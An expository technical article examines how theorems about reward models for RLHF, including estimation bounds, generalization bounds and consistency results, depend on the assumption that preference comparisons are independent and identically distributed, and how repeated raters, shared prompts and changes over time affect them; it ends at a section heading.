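# The assumption of independent, identically distributed comparisons in reward-model guarantees

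## Reward models, comparisons and what a guarantee promises

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, the reward. The more people like a response, the higher its reward should be. Developers of language models use reward models in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides into three steps. Developers first train a language model that can follow users' requests. They then collect people's preferences between responses and fit a reward model to them. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its responses get higher rewards. They use the reward model in place of human judgments in this last step because people could never judge every response themselves.

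Several theorems show that, with enough recorded preferences, a fitted reward model approaches the reward that people have in mind, or predicts their new choices about as well as their old ones. But most of these theorems assume that every recorded preference is an independent draw from one fixed distribution. In practice, the preferences come from a limited pool of people who answer repeatedly, over weeks or months, about responses from models that keep changing. How much of each theorem still holds under those conditions depends on where its proof uses the assumption.

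### How developers collect comparisons

Each data point is a comparison, which consists of a prompt, two responses, and one person's choice between the responses. That person, the rater, may be a paid worker or an ordinary chatbot user. The prompt and the two responses form the query, and the rater's choice is its label.

Lambert describes how developers usually buy comparisons. A developer hires a data vendor and agrees with it on written instructions, and the vendor's workers then mark which of the competing responses they prefer. Many interfaces offer a graded scale, from a strong preference for one response to a strong preference for the other, but developers commonly keep only which response was preferred before training. The responses usually come from the developer's current family of models, because a reward model works best on text that resembles its training data. Batches arrive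 weekly, over about six weeks for a typical smaller contract, and developers expect to discard more of the early batches than of the late ones. Some chat products also collect comparisons from their users by showing them two responses to the same question.

Outsiders know little about the datasets behind the leading models, not even the balance between human and AI feedback, so public datasets have to serve as a guide. *ResponseRank* (2025) uses one of them, MultiPref, in its experiments. MultiPref has 10,461 queries with four answers to each, two from experts with a graduate degree in the relevant field and two from crowdworkers. Only 227 people gave those answers, an average of about 184 each. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, released a much larger set of 233,319 comparisons from raters in five countries. For more than 2,500 of the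 prompts, at least ten people judged the same responses. NVIDIA's *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) has three to five independent raters per query, from a pool of more than 6,400.

### The Bradley-Terry model

To turn choices into scores, a developer needs an assumption about how the two relate. The standard one is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If a response $y_1$ to a prompt $x$ has reward $r(x,y_1)$ and its rival has reward $r(x,y_2)$, then

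$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function. When two responses have equal rewards, each has a probability of 0.5 of being preferred. A reward gap of 1 raises the probability for the better response to $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or about 0.73, and a gap of 2 raises it to about 0.88.

The formula depends only on the gap between the two rewards, so adding 5 to every reward changes no probability. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) point out in *Pointwise or Pairwise* that the same holds for adding an amount that depends only on the prompt. The "true reward" in the theorems is therefore defined only up to such shifts.

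The formula doesn't specify the source of the randomness. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, describe one common reading. Every response has a fixed reward, each rater adds a personal bias to it, and the rater picks the response with the higher total. The randomness comes from which rater answers. If the difference between a rater's two biases follows a logistic distribution, the result is the Bradley-Terry formula. On this reading, 0.73 is the share of raters who would choose the better response, and asking the same rater the same question twice adds no information. The same formula also results if each rater's own choice is random, in which case asking twice does help. Data with only one choice per rater can't distinguish the two readings, but they differ considerably when raters answer more than once.

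Fitting works by maximum likelihood: the developer looks for the rewards under which the observed choices are most probable. Suppose 100 different raters compare the same two responses and 73 choose the first. The most probable gap is the one whose predicted share is also 0.73, namely $\ln(73/27)$, or 0.99. With many queries and a reward model $r_\theta$, whose parameters are the numbers $\theta$, the developer maximizes the log-likelihood

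$$\ell(\theta)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\sigma\big(r_\theta(x_i,y_i^{+})-r_\theta(x_i,y_i^{-})\big),$$

where $y_i^{+}$ is the response that the rater chose in comparison $i$ and $y_i^{-}$ the one that lost. A comparison that the model gets right by a gap of 1 costs 0.31 in this sum, and one that it gets wrong by the same gap costs 1.31. The parameters that maximize the sum are the maximum-likelihood estimate, $\hat\theta$. Summing logarithms amounts to multiplying the probabilities of the single choices, which already treats those choices as independent of one another once the queries are fixed.

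A reward model computes scores from features of the text instead of learning a separate score for each response. A given response typically appears in a single comparison, and no method can learn its score from that alone, but every comparison provides information about the same parameters $\theta$. Sun and colleagues contrast this with a public arena in which people vote between the responses of competing language models. The arena had 1.7 million comparisons among 130 models, and each model appeared in more than 26,000 on average, which is ample for estimating a separate score for each. In the simplest theory, from Zhu, Jordan and Jiao's *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (2023), the reward is a weighted sum of $d$ fixed features and $\theta$ is the list of weights.

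### Consistency, estimation bounds and generalization bounds

Consistency, the weakest of the guarantees, means that the estimate converges to the truth as the number of comparisons grows without limit. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove the central part of this guarantee in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* If some Bradley-Terry reward describes the preferences exactly, and the reward model can represent it, then the best fit to unlimited data reproduces the preference probability for essentially every pair that the collection process can generate. A developer can conclude from this that more data is worth buying, but not how much is enough. In the paper's simulation, which used a known true reward, the mean error of the predicted probabilities fell from 6.9 percentage points with 128 comparisons to 2.8 with 131,072, about a thousand times as many.

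An estimation bound limits the distance between $\hat\theta$ and the true parameters at a given sample size. Zhu and colleagues show that, with high probability, this distance shrinks at least as fast as $\sqrt{d/n}$, so four times as many comparisons halve the bound. A developer can use such a bound to put an error bar on the reward gap between two responses, at least where the data cover the features in which they differ. But the bound does not guarantee that the reward is safe to optimize, because the highest fitted reward can belong to a response that the data hardly cover. Zhu and colleagues construct a case with four possible responses where always picking the one with the highest fitted reward loses at least 0.1 in expected true reward, however many comparisons the developer collects.

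A generalization bound concerns a reward model's predictions, not its parameters. It limits the gap between the model's error on its training comparisons and its expected error on new ones from the same distribution. *VRM* (2026) gives a recent example, which counts an error whenever the rejected response scores at least as high as the chosen one. If a reward model errs on 25 percent of its training comparisons and the theorem limits the gap to 3 percentage points with 95 percent confidence, the developer can expect, with the same confidence, errors on at most 28 percent of new comparisons. The bound doesn't assume a true reward or a Bradley-Terry model, so in one respect it is the most robust of the guarantees.

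The assumption that all comparisons come from the same distribution is fragile, because that distribution covers the prompts, the raters and the models that write the responses. RLHF itself changes the model that writes the responses. In *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) start from comparisons between responses that the language model wrote before reinforcement learning. As training goes on, the model's responses drift away from the ones that were compared. If the reward model cannot represent human preferences exactly, then even with unlimited comparisons it learns only the best approximation for the old responses, which may be poor for the new ones.

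### Coins, bags and de Finetti's theorem

All these results assume that the comparisons are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), which are two separate conditions. Coin tosses are independent if the results of some carry no information about the others. They are identically distributed if heads has the same chance on every toss. Alternating a fair coin with a bent one that lands heads 80 percent of the time gives independent tosses that are not identically distributed. Tossing a fair coin once and writing the result down a hundred times gives entries that are identically distributed, since each is heads with probability one half, but they are not independent, and the whole list contains only as much information as one toss.

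Exchangeability is a weaker condition than i.i.d. Random quantities are exchangeable if reordering them does not change their joint distribution. For example, half the coins in a bag land heads 30 percent of the time and the other half 70 percent. Someone draws one coin, without knowing which kind it is, and tosses it repeatedly. Reordering a sequence of tosses does not change its probability (heads-heads-tails and tails-heads-heads both have probability 0.105), so the tosses are exchangeable. But they are not independent. The chance of heads is 0.5 on the first toss and 0.58 after one head, because the first head makes it likelier that the coin is the 70-percent kind. In general, i.i.d. quantities are always exchangeable and exchangeable quantities are always identically distributed, but neither statement holds in reverse (Kuchibhotla, 2020, *Exchangeability, Conformal Prediction, and Rank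 Tests*).

Around 1930 the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that any infinite exchangeable sequence of heads and tails has the same distribution as repeated tosses of a coin whose weight is itself random (*Computable de Finetti measures*, 2009). Later versions cover much more general data, including records such as comparisons. An infinite sequence is exchangeable exactly when there is a random distribution $\mathbf{P}$ such that, once $\mathbf{P}$ is fixed, the observations are i.i.d. draws from it. The share of observations with any given property then converges to the probability that $\mathbf{P}$ assigns to that property.

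That limit can be random. For a coin drawn from the bag, the share of heads settles at 0.3 or 0.7, never at the overall average of 0.5. After 10,000 tosses, the share still has a standard deviation of 0.20, compared with 0.005 for a coin known to be fair. Tossing one coin from the bag can't reveal this randomness, because it produces the same kind of record as an ordinary i.i.d. sequence.

For reward models, the written instructions might play the role of the coin. Suppose one vendor's instructions happen to lead every rater to favor longer answers. As more comparisons are collected under those instructions, the estimate converges to the reward of raters who follow them. A generalization bound still holds for new comparisons made under the same instructions, because the data are i.i.d. once the instructions are fixed. A developer who wants to know what people prefer without that influence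 gets no such assurance at any sample size.

The theorem requires an infinite sequence. If someone draws both marbles from a bag containing one red and one blue, the two draws are exchangeable, but the second marble is always the other color. No hidden common factor can produce that pattern, because sharing a factor makes repeats more likely. The restriction matters little for comparisons as long as the developer could, in principle, keep collecting them in the same way indefinitely.

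### Exchangeable raters, prompts and dates

Suppose a dataset of realistic size has 10,000 comparisons from 50 raters. Each rater made 200 comparisons, 100 in each of two waves some months apart, and every comparison has its own prompt. The number of comparisons per rater is close to MultiPref's, but there are fewer raters.

Exchangeability across raters means that renumbering the 50 raters would not change the joint distribution of the data. This is reasonable if the vendor recruited them all in the same way. It would fail for MultiPref as a whole, because crowdworkers and experts are not interchangeable, but it might still hold within each group. The condition applies to the 50 raters' blocks of 200 comparisons. It does not make the 10,000 individual comparisons exchangeable, because one rater's answers tend to resemble each other more than they resemble another rater's, so swapping a single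 answer between two raters would change the joint distribution.

The same applies to prompts. Lee and colleagues study data in which prompts are i.i.d. draws but each has several responses, and they note that the individual records are then not i.i.d. The prompts are still exchangeable if each is grouped with its records. The invented dataset avoids the issue by using each prompt once, but MultiPref has only 5,323 distinct prompts for its 10,461 queries.

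Exchangeability across dates is the hardest to defend. It requires that swapping a comparison from the first wave with one from the second would leave the joint distribution unchanged. The collection process that Lambert describes makes this less plausible, because the early weeks are for calibration and the responses come from whatever models are current. Exchangeability allows for an influence that stays constant throughout, such as a single set of instructions, but not for a trend. The dataset also contains far less information about dates than about raters, since 50 people give a fair idea of how much raters vary, while two waves give only one difference between dates.

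## Where the proofs use independence and identical distribution

Theorists usually state their results for i.i.d. comparisons, but not every proof needs the whole assumption. The standard estimation bound uses independence in only one step, and only for the raters' answers. It doesn't use identical distribution at all. Generalization bounds need both conditions to hold for entire comparisons, including the prompt and the two responses. A dataset can therefore meet the estimation bound's conditions but violate those of a generalization bound.

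### The estimation bound for linear rewards

The estimation bound of Zhu and colleagues, Lemma 3.1, concerns linear rewards. Write $\phi(x,y)$ for the list of $d$ features and $\theta^{\star}$ for the true weights, so that the true reward is $\theta^{\star\top}\phi(x,y)$. In a language model, the features would be the numbers that the network computes just before its last layer. Since only reward gaps affect choices, query $i$ enters the proof through the difference between its two responses' features,

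$$z_i=\phi(x_i,y_{i1})-\phi(x_i,y_{i2}),$$

and a rater prefers the first response with probability $p_i=\sigma(\theta^{\star\top}z_i)$.

The proof begins with the curvature of the likelihood. Let $f(\theta)=-\ell(\theta)/n$ be the negative log-likelihood per comparison, which the maximum-likelihood estimate minimizes. If $f$ curves steeply upward around $\theta^{\star}$, its minimum can be far from $\theta^{\star}$ only if the answers have tilted it strongly. Its matrix of second derivatives is

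$$\nabla^2 f(\theta)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \sigma(\theta^\top z_i)\big(1-\sigma(\theta^\top z_i)\big)\,z_iz_i^\top .$$

In this formula, the curvature depends only on the queries and the weights, not on the raters' answers, so this part of the proof would hold even if the answers were not independent or identically distributed.

Each query adds the most curvature when its two responses have equal rewards, because the factor in front of $z_iz_i^\top$ is then $1/4$. The factor falls as the gap grows. When nearly everyone prefers the same response, the answers reveal little about the exact size of the gap. To keep the factor away from zero, Zhu and colleagues assume that no feature list is longer than $L$ (as a vector) and that the weights are no longer than $B$. No reward gap can then exceed $2LB$, and the factor is at least

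$$\gamma=\frac{1}{2+e^{2LB}+e^{-2LB}}.$$

The lemma's statement has $LB$ in the exponents, but its proof derives $2LB$, which is correct because two rewards between $-LB$ and $LB$ can differ by as much as $2LB$. The value of $\gamma$ is 0.20 if rewards can differ by at most 1, and 0.0066 if they can differ by as much as 5.

The proof then turns to the slope of $f$ at the true weights. Let $c_i$ be 1 if the rater chose the first response and 0 otherwise. The slope is

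$$\nabla f(\theta^{\star})=-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n V_i z_i,\qquad V_i=c_i-p_i .$$

$V_i$ is the part of answer $i$ that the true reward does not predict. If the first response has a 73 percent chance of winning, $V_i$ is 0.27 when it wins and $-0.73$ when it loses, so its mean is zero. The slope of the loss at $\theta^{\star}$ measures how much these chance deviations have tilted it.

Write $\Delta=\hat\theta-\theta^{\star}$ for the error in the estimate, and let $\Sigma=\frac1n\sum_i z_iz_i^\top$. The curvature and the slope together give

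$$\gamma\,\|\Delta\|_{\Sigma}\le\|\nabla f(\theta^{\star})\|_{\Sigma^{-1}},\qquad \|\Delta\|_{\Sigma}^2=\Delta^\top\Sigma\Delta=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n(\Delta^\top z_i)^2 .$$

$\Delta^\top z_i$ is the error in the fitted reward gap for query $i$, so the norm on the left, $\|\Delta\|_\Sigma$, is the root-mean-square error in the reward gaps over the queries in the dataset. If the queries do not cover every direction of the feature space, Zhu and colleagues add a small multiple $\lambda$ of the identity matrix to $\Sigma$, which puts an extra term $\lambda B^2$ under the square root in the final bound.

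It remains to show that the slope is small, and this is where independence comes in. The squared size of the slope is a quadratic form in the deviations:

$$\|\nabla f(\theta^{\star})\|^2_{\Sigma^{-1}}=V^\top M V=\sum_{i=1}^n\sum_{j=1}^n M_{ij}V_iV_j .$$

The matrix $M$ depends only on the queries. With 10,000 comparisons, the double sum has 100 million terms. Zhu and colleagues define $V$ as a random vector "with independent components", each with mean zero. The product $V_iV_j$ of two different deviations then averages to zero, and only the 10,000 terms with $i=j$ contribute to the expected value. Each $V_i^2$ averages $p_i(1-p_i)$, which is at most $1/4$, and the diagonal entries of $M$ add up to at most $d/n$. The expected value of the whole sum is therefore at most $d/4n$. A concentration inequality for quadratic forms shows that the sum rarely exceeds this by much, and the lemma follows.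 With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\|\hat\theta-\theta^{\star}\|_{\Sigma}\le C\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{\gamma^2 n}},$$

where $C$ is a constant that does not depend on the data.

For example, suppose there are 100 features and 10,000 comparisons, and that no gap can exceed 1. The expected squared slope is at most 0.0025. Taking the square root, 0.05, and dividing by $\gamma$ gives a root-mean-square error of at most about 0.25, a quarter of the largest possible gap. If gaps can reach 5, the same calculation gives a bound of 7.5, which is useless because it exceeds the largest possible gap. The actual error may be much smaller, because $\gamma$ is calculated as if every query had the largest gap allowed. But even when the bound is useful, the proof depends on all the cross terms canceling. If instead there is one feature, all queries are the same, and every rater copies the first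 rater's answer, the squared slope equals $V_1^2$ no matter how many answers the developer collects.

### What the lemma needs from raters, prompts and dates

The lemma assumes two things about the raters' answers. First, the same weights $\theta^{\star}$ must generate every answer, since otherwise the deviations do not have mean zero. A rater who puts more weight on length than $\theta^{\star}$ does will choose the longer response more often than $p_i$ predicts, and those deviations will not average out. Second, the answers must be independent of one another given the queries.

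These conditions do not require a new rater for every comparison. One person could label all 10,000 queries if each answer were a new random draw with the probabilities that the shared reward implies. But if the randomness comes from which rater answers, several answers from one person are independent only if that person's biases on different queries are unrelated. Sun and colleagues assume this by drawing the logistic bias difference independently for each query. A rater who consistently preferred long answers would violate this assumption. So whether the invented dataset, with 50 raters and 200 comparisons each, satisfies Lemma 3.1 depends on how people make choices, not on the number of comparisons.

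The lemma holds for whatever queries the dataset contains, because the proof treats them as given. A developer could choose the prompts by hand, take them all from one textbook, or use a single prompt fifty times, as long as the developer chooses them without looking at the answers. If a vendor asks a follow-up question only when the first rater picks the longer response, the presence of the follow-up reveals the first answer, and $V_1$ no longer has mean zero conditional on the queries.

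The dates of the comparisons matter just as little, as long as the raters' standards stay the same. In the invented dataset, the first wave could consist of coding questions and the second of medical ones, with responses from different language models. The deviations would have different distributions in the two waves, since $p_i$ would differ, but the proof doesn't require the distributions to match. It does require the same $\theta^{\star}$ in both waves. If the raters started to value brevity more between the waves, no single set of weights would give every deviation a mean of zero.

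The drawback of this tolerance is that the lemma limits the error only on average over the queries in the dataset. Suppose one feature records whether a response contains code. In 1 percent of the queries, the two responses differ by one unit in this feature and in nothing else, and the other queries do not involve it. The error in that feature's weight can then be as much as ten times the root-mean-square error. In the favorable example above, the overall error was at most 0.25, so the limit for the code feature would be 2.5. The developer can calculate this limit before collecting any answers, since $\Sigma$ depends only on the queries.

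### From a fitted reward to a policy

The proofs require a fixed distribution of prompts when a developer uses the fitted reward to choose responses. Zhu and colleagues judge a policy, which is a rule that selects a response to each prompt, by its expected true reward over prompts from a distribution $\rho$.

Their example with four responses shows why a small average error is not enough. The true rewards are $-0.9$, $-1$, $0$ and $0.1$. One comparison is between the second and third responses, and all the others are between the first two. With probability 0.27, the rater in that one comparison prefers the second response, which is worse. The only evidence about a feature that the first two responses share is then misleading. The fitted reward ranks those two responses above the others, and the policy loses at least 1 compared with the best choice. The failure occurs even though the raters'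 answers are all independent.

The remedy in Theorem 3.2 is to be pessimistic. Lemma 3.1 gives a region around $\hat\theta$ that contains the true weights with high probability. For each policy, the developer calculates the lowest expected reward under any weights in that region, and then picks the policy for which this lowest value is highest. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the policy's shortfall from the best possible policy $\pi^{\star}$ is at most a constant times the radius of the region multiplied by

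$$\big\|\Sigma^{-1/2}\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho}\big[\phi(x,\pi^{\star}(x))-v\big]\big\| .$$

This factor measures how well the queries cover the features of the best responses. The reference vector $v$ can be chosen arbitrarily because only reward gaps matter. In the example with four responses, the factor is close to 1 because nearly every comparison concerns the one feature that the best response has. The pessimistic policy's shortfall therefore shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$.

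Zhu and colleagues describe the training prompts as draws from $\rho$, but their proof of Theorem 3.2 doesn't use that assumption. It uses Lemma 3.1 and the fact that the algorithm averages over the correct $\rho$ when it compares policies. A developer could collect comparisons on an unrelated set of prompts and still apply the theorem, though poor coverage might make the bound very large. But if users start asking other kinds of questions after release, $\rho$ is no longer correct, and the guarantee still describes the earlier mix of prompts.

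### Why generalization bounds need more

A generalization bound makes a promise about new comparisons, so the comparisons in hand have to be representative of the new ones. Ackermann and colleagues give a full proof for the ordinary case, in which the distribution does not change. They assume that the comparisons, each with its prompt, winner and loser, are i.i.d. draws. Let $\mathcal{L}(\theta)$ be the expected loss on a new comparison, where the loss is the comparison's negative log-likelihood. Let $\theta^{\circ}$ be the parameters with the lowest expected loss. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

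$$\mathcal{L}(\hat\theta)-\mathcal{L}(\theta^{\circ})\le 4\,\mathfrak{R}_n+C_l\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}},$$

where $C_l$ is the largest possible loss and $\mathfrak{R}_n$ measures the flexibility of the reward model. The benchmark $\theta^{\circ}$ is only the best-fitting reward, so the raters need not share a true one.

The proof bounds the largest gap, over all parameters, between the average loss on the training comparisons and the expected loss. It first shows that this largest gap is close to its expected value. Replacing one comparison changes the average loss by at most $C_l/n$, so McDiarmid's inequality gives the square-root term above. The inequality requires independent inputs, which here are whole comparisons. If rewards lie between $-1$ and 1, $C_l$ is 2.13. With 10,000 comparisons and 95 percent confidence, the square-root term is 0.058, compared with a loss of 0.69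 for a model that gives every choice a probability of 0.5.

The expected value of the largest gap still needs a limit, and the argument for it depends most directly on the i.i.d. assumption. Ackermann and colleagues introduce a "ghost sample", a second set of $n$ comparisons that nobody collects. The ghost comparisons are independent of the real ones and come from the same distribution. Their average loss therefore has the same expected value as the loss on a new comparison, and it can stand in for $\mathcal{L}(\theta)$. The proof pairs each real comparison $t_i$ with a ghost comparison $t_i'$ and considers

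$$\mathbb{E}\,\sup_{\theta}\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\big[l(t_i;\theta)-l(t_i';\theta)\big],$$

where $l$ is the loss on one comparison and the supremum picks the parameters for which the difference is largest.

Swapping comparison 17 with its ghost reverses the sign of the seventeenth difference. Since both are independent draws from the same distribution, the swap leaves the joint distribution of all the comparisons unchanged. The same is true of any set of swaps, so the proof can toss a fair coin for each pair to decide whether to swap it. The differences now carry random signs $s_i=\pm1$, and the expected value is at most twice

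$$\mathbb{E}\,\sup_{\theta}\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n s_i\,l(t_i;\theta).$$

This is the Rademacher complexity of the losses. It measures how closely a reward model can match random signs, and thus how easily it could fit noise. Replacing the losses with the reward gaps then gives $\mathfrak{R}_n$. For models with a fixed number of bounded parameters, this complexity goes to zero as $n$ grows, which makes the bound useful.

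The swaps fail if comparisons depend on one another. Suppose the same rater, who likes long answers, made comparisons 17 and 18. Swapping only comparison 17 puts another rater's answer next to this rater's, and the two no longer share the preference for length. This changes the joint distribution, so the proof can't introduce random signs. Two comparisons that share a prompt cause the same problem, even if different people answer independently. If a developer collects 1,000 answers on each of ten prompts, Lemma 3.1 applies to all 10,000 answers, provided they are independent and share a reward. But the data contain only ten draws from the distribution of prompts, and a generalization bound for new prompts can't count them as 10,000 draws.

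Changes over time affect a different part of the proof, the step from past comparisons to future ones. If comparison 17 dates from January, its ghost can also come from January's distribution, and the swap is still valid as long as the comparisons are independent. The bound then limits the expected loss averaged over the dates in the dataset. A developer usually cares about the loss on comparisons that raters will make next month, and the two losses are guaranteed to be equal only if the distribution stays the same.

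Theorem 6.7 of Pukdee and colleagues combines both kinds of argument. Like Lemma 3.1, it concerns the error in the reward gaps, and its proof uses the same lower limit on curvature. But it allows nonlinear reward models and measures the error on a separate test distribution. It also makes the stronger sampling assumption, that the comparisons are i.i.d. draws. The proof uses this assumption when it cites the standard Rademacher result, which contains the ghost-sample argument. As stated, the theorem assumes that the winner and the loser come from two separate distributions, as if one generator produced good responses and another bad ones, but the proof only needs the choices to follow a Bradley-Terry reward that the model can represent.

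The extra generality makes the bound weaker. For a linear reward model with bounded weights, the bound on the squared error in Theorem 6.7 shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$. Halving the bound on the error itself therefore takes 16 times as many comparisons, versus four times as many under Lemma 3.1.

The theorem relaxes one part of the i.i.d. assumption by letting the test comparisons follow a different distribution from the training comparisons. How much this loosens the bound depends on a quantity that Pukdee and colleagues call connectivity. It measures how little two reward functions in the model class can differ on the training comparisons relative to how much they differ on the test responses. If two reward functions agree on every training comparison but disagree on the test responses, connectivity is zero and the bound is infinite.

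Pukdee and colleagues also estimated a version of connectivity on real data. They trained linear reward models on 10,000 comparisons from each of four public datasets and tested all four models on UltraFeedback comparisons that another reward model had relabeled. The model trained on UltraFeedback predicted 82 percent of the test labels, and the others predicted 78, 75 and 74 percent. The two least accurate models had the lowest connectivity, which fits the theory. But this version of connectivity should equal 1 when the training and test distributions coincide, and the estimate was about 0.0009 for UltraFeedback, lower than the 0.0015 for a different dataset, SHP. Since the bound divides by connectivity, values this small make it more than 600 times larger, too large to serve as an error bar. For a linear model, connectivity reflects the single worst-covered direction among all the features,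 which may be why it is so small. Connectivity might help to rank datasets, but these results do not support using it to calculate a guarantee.

### Reward models built from neural networks

Most reward models are neural networks that developers train as a whole, so fixed features and linear rewards don't describe them well. Zhu and colleagues extend Lemma 3.1 to nonlinear rewards with bounded values, slopes and curvature. The requirements for raters, prompts and dates stay the same, because the deviations $V_i$ play the same role. But the bound has an additional term that depends on how strongly the reward function curves in its parameters, and this term does not shrink as comparisons accumulate. In 2023, Zhu and colleagues left open how to remove it.

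Sun and colleagues prove a bound that does go to zero, for a network that computes rewards from fixed embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a prompt and response). They measure error as an expectation over preference probabilities, so the bound can only hold if the training pairs are representative of the pairs in that expectation. In this respect it resembles a generalization bound. It also assumes a fixed true utility for each response, the independent logistic biases described above, and a smooth relation between embeddings and rewards. Training must also bring the network close to its lowest achievable loss. Sun and colleagues admit that it is unrealistic to expect training to find the exact minimum, and a developer has no obvious way to check how close it came.

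Apart from logarithmic factors, the error in this theorem shrinks at the rate

$$n^{-\frac{(1+\alpha)\beta}{(1+\alpha)\beta+d}},$$

where $d$ is the length of the embedding, $\beta$ describes the smoothness of the true preference probabilities, and $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, describes a further kind of regularity. With $\alpha=1$, $\beta=2$ and an embedding of 1,000 numbers, the exponent is about $-0.004$. Halving the bound would take roughly $2^{251}$ times as many comparisons. Real rewards may depend on far fewer than 1,000 dimensions, and networks may learn much faster than this, but the theorem does not show it. It is best read as a proof of consistency. It tells a developer that the method approaches the true reward gaps eventually, without giving a useful error bar for any realistic dataset.

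Converting preference probabilities into rewards magnifies errors, which also affects Lemma 3.1. A small error in a preference probability $p$ becomes an error about $1/(p(1-p))$ times as large in the reward gap. The factor is 4 when raters are evenly split and about 101 when 99 percent of them agree. Sun and colleagues conclude that developers should compare responses with similar rewards. This is compatible with Lemma 3.1 if developers choose the pairs in advance, for instance with an older reward model trained on other data.

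### Separate scores on a fixed comparison graph

The classical Bradley-Terry model gives every item its own score and uses no features. Its consistency results are the clearest evidence that random queries are unnecessary. Zhu and colleagues obtained Lemma 3.1 by generalizing a theorem that Nihar Shah and colleagues proved for this setting in 2015, and they recover the setting by giving each response its own feature. The matrix $\Sigma$ then becomes the Laplacian of a graph in which a line joins two items if someone has compared them. The Laplacian records which items are joined and how often people have compared them.

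The graph can have any shape, provided that it is connected. If it has two separate parts, the scores in each part can shift by a different constant without changing the probabilities of the comparisons in the graph, so no amount of data on those comparisons can determine how scores in one part compare with scores in the other. If the graph is connected, the answers are independent, and the true scores are bounded, then the estimated scores converge to the true ones as every line in the graph accumulates more answers. A random process or a tournament organizer can draw the graph, as long as the answers do not influence it.

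The shape of the comparison graph affects how quickly the scores converge. Suppose a developer divides a fixed number of comparisons evenly among pairs of ten responses. If the comparisons cover all 45 pairs, the second-smallest eigenvalue of the graph's Laplacian is 0.22. If they form a chain, linking the first response to the second, the second to the third and so on, the eigenvalue is 0.011. The bound on the squared error in the scores is inversely proportional to this eigenvalue, so it is about 20 times larger for the chain. Errors accumulate along the chain because the gap between the first and last scores is the sum of nine estimated gaps.

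Ordinary reward-model data don't form a connected comparison graph. If 10,000 comparisons cover 20,000 different responses, the graph consists of 10,000 separate pairs, and connecting all the responses would take at least 19,999 comparisons. Sun and colleagues note that estimating $N$ separate scores from random comparisons requires at least on the order of $N\log N$ of them. For a reward model with shared features, the feature differences between compared responses must instead cover every direction that matters. Like connectivity, this requirement depends on which responses are compared, not on how the developer sampled the comparisons.

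The table below compares the theorems. For the policy theorem and Theorem 6.7, it distinguishes the prompts in the training data from the prompts the guarantee covers.

| Theorem | Raters | Prompts | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lemma 3.1, Zhu and colleagues: error in a linear reward | One shared reward; answers independent given the queries | Any, if chosen without sight of the answers | Queries may change, but the shared reward may not |
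| Theorem 3.2, Zhu and colleagues: shortfall of a pessimistic policy | One shared reward; answers independent given the queries | Any training prompts chosen without sight of the answers; known distribution for the policy's prompts | The shared reward and the distribution of the policy's prompts stay the same |
| Separate scores on a fixed graph, Zhu and colleagues | One shared set of scores; answers independent given the graph | Any connected graph, chosen without sight of the answers | Scores stay the same |
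| Neural-network bound, Sun and colleagues | One true utility per response; independent logistic biases | Training pairs representative of new pairs | Utilities and the distribution of pairs stay the same |
| Theorem 6.7, Pukdee and colleagues: error in reward gaps | One shared reward; whole comparisons i.i.d. | Training prompts i.i.d.; test prompts may differ, at a cost set by connectivity | Training distribution and shared reward stay the same |
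| Ordinary-case bound, Ackermann and colleagues: loss on new comparisons | May disagree; whole comparisons i.i.d. | I.i.d. draws from one distribution | Nothing may change between the training comparisons and the new ones |

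## Many comparisons from the same rater, prompt or ranking

The invented dataset has 50 raters with 200 comparisons each, so 1.99 million of the cross terms $V_iV_j$ in the proof of Lemma 3.1 involve two answers from the same rater. If a rater likes length more than most people do, that rater's terms add up instead of canceling. Comparisons that share a prompt or come from a single ranking can cause the same problem.

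### Why the estimate can survive when the error bars do not

Statisticians studied this problem long before reward models existed. Cattelan (2012), in *Models for Paired Comparison Data*, points out that answers are independent if a different person makes each comparison, but probably not if one person makes several. In one of the review's examples, 303 students in Vienna compared six European universities two at a time, each judging up to 15 pairs, for a total of 4,454 answers. A model that treats all the answers as independent puts St. Gallen ahead of Milan by 0.085, with a standard error of 0.043 and a p-value of 0.02. If dependence within students raised the variance of that difference by 45 percent, the p-value would rise to 0.05, the usual threshold for significance.

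The estimate itself can still be sound. Suppose the Bradley-Terry model is right for each comparison on its own, so that a share $p_i$ of all potential raters would choose the first response to query $i$. A single rater's deviations may lean one way, but across raters they average to zero. Apart from its sign and scale, the slope at the true weights is a sum with one contribution from each rater,

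$$s_g=\sum_{i\in g}V_iz_i,$$

where $g$ is the set of comparisons that the rater made. These contributions have mean zero, and they are independent if the raters work separately. As the number of raters grows, their average goes to zero and $\hat\theta$ converges to $\theta^{\star}$. More comparisons from the same 50 raters don't have this effect, because they only reveal more precisely what those 50 people prefer.

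Davezies, D'Haultfœuille and Guyonvarch (2018), in *Asymptotic results under multiway clustering*, prove a general version of this result. It covers logistic models that a researcher fits as if the observations were independent. With enough groups, the estimate is approximately normally distributed around the truth, but its variance is not the one that standard software reports. The usual formula relies on the curvature of the likelihood alone, which is valid only if the cross terms vanish. The corrected variance is

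$$\widehat{\operatorname{Var}}(\hat\theta)=H^{-1}\Big(\sum_g \hat s_g\hat s_g^\top\Big)H^{-1},$$

where $H$ is $n$ times the curvature matrix $\nabla^2 f$ and $\hat s_g$ is the rater's contribution, calculated with the fitted weights. If a rater's 200 deviations mostly cancel, $\hat s_g$ is small. If they all lean toward longer responses, it is large, and the error bar for the length feature widens accordingly.

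### Effective sample size

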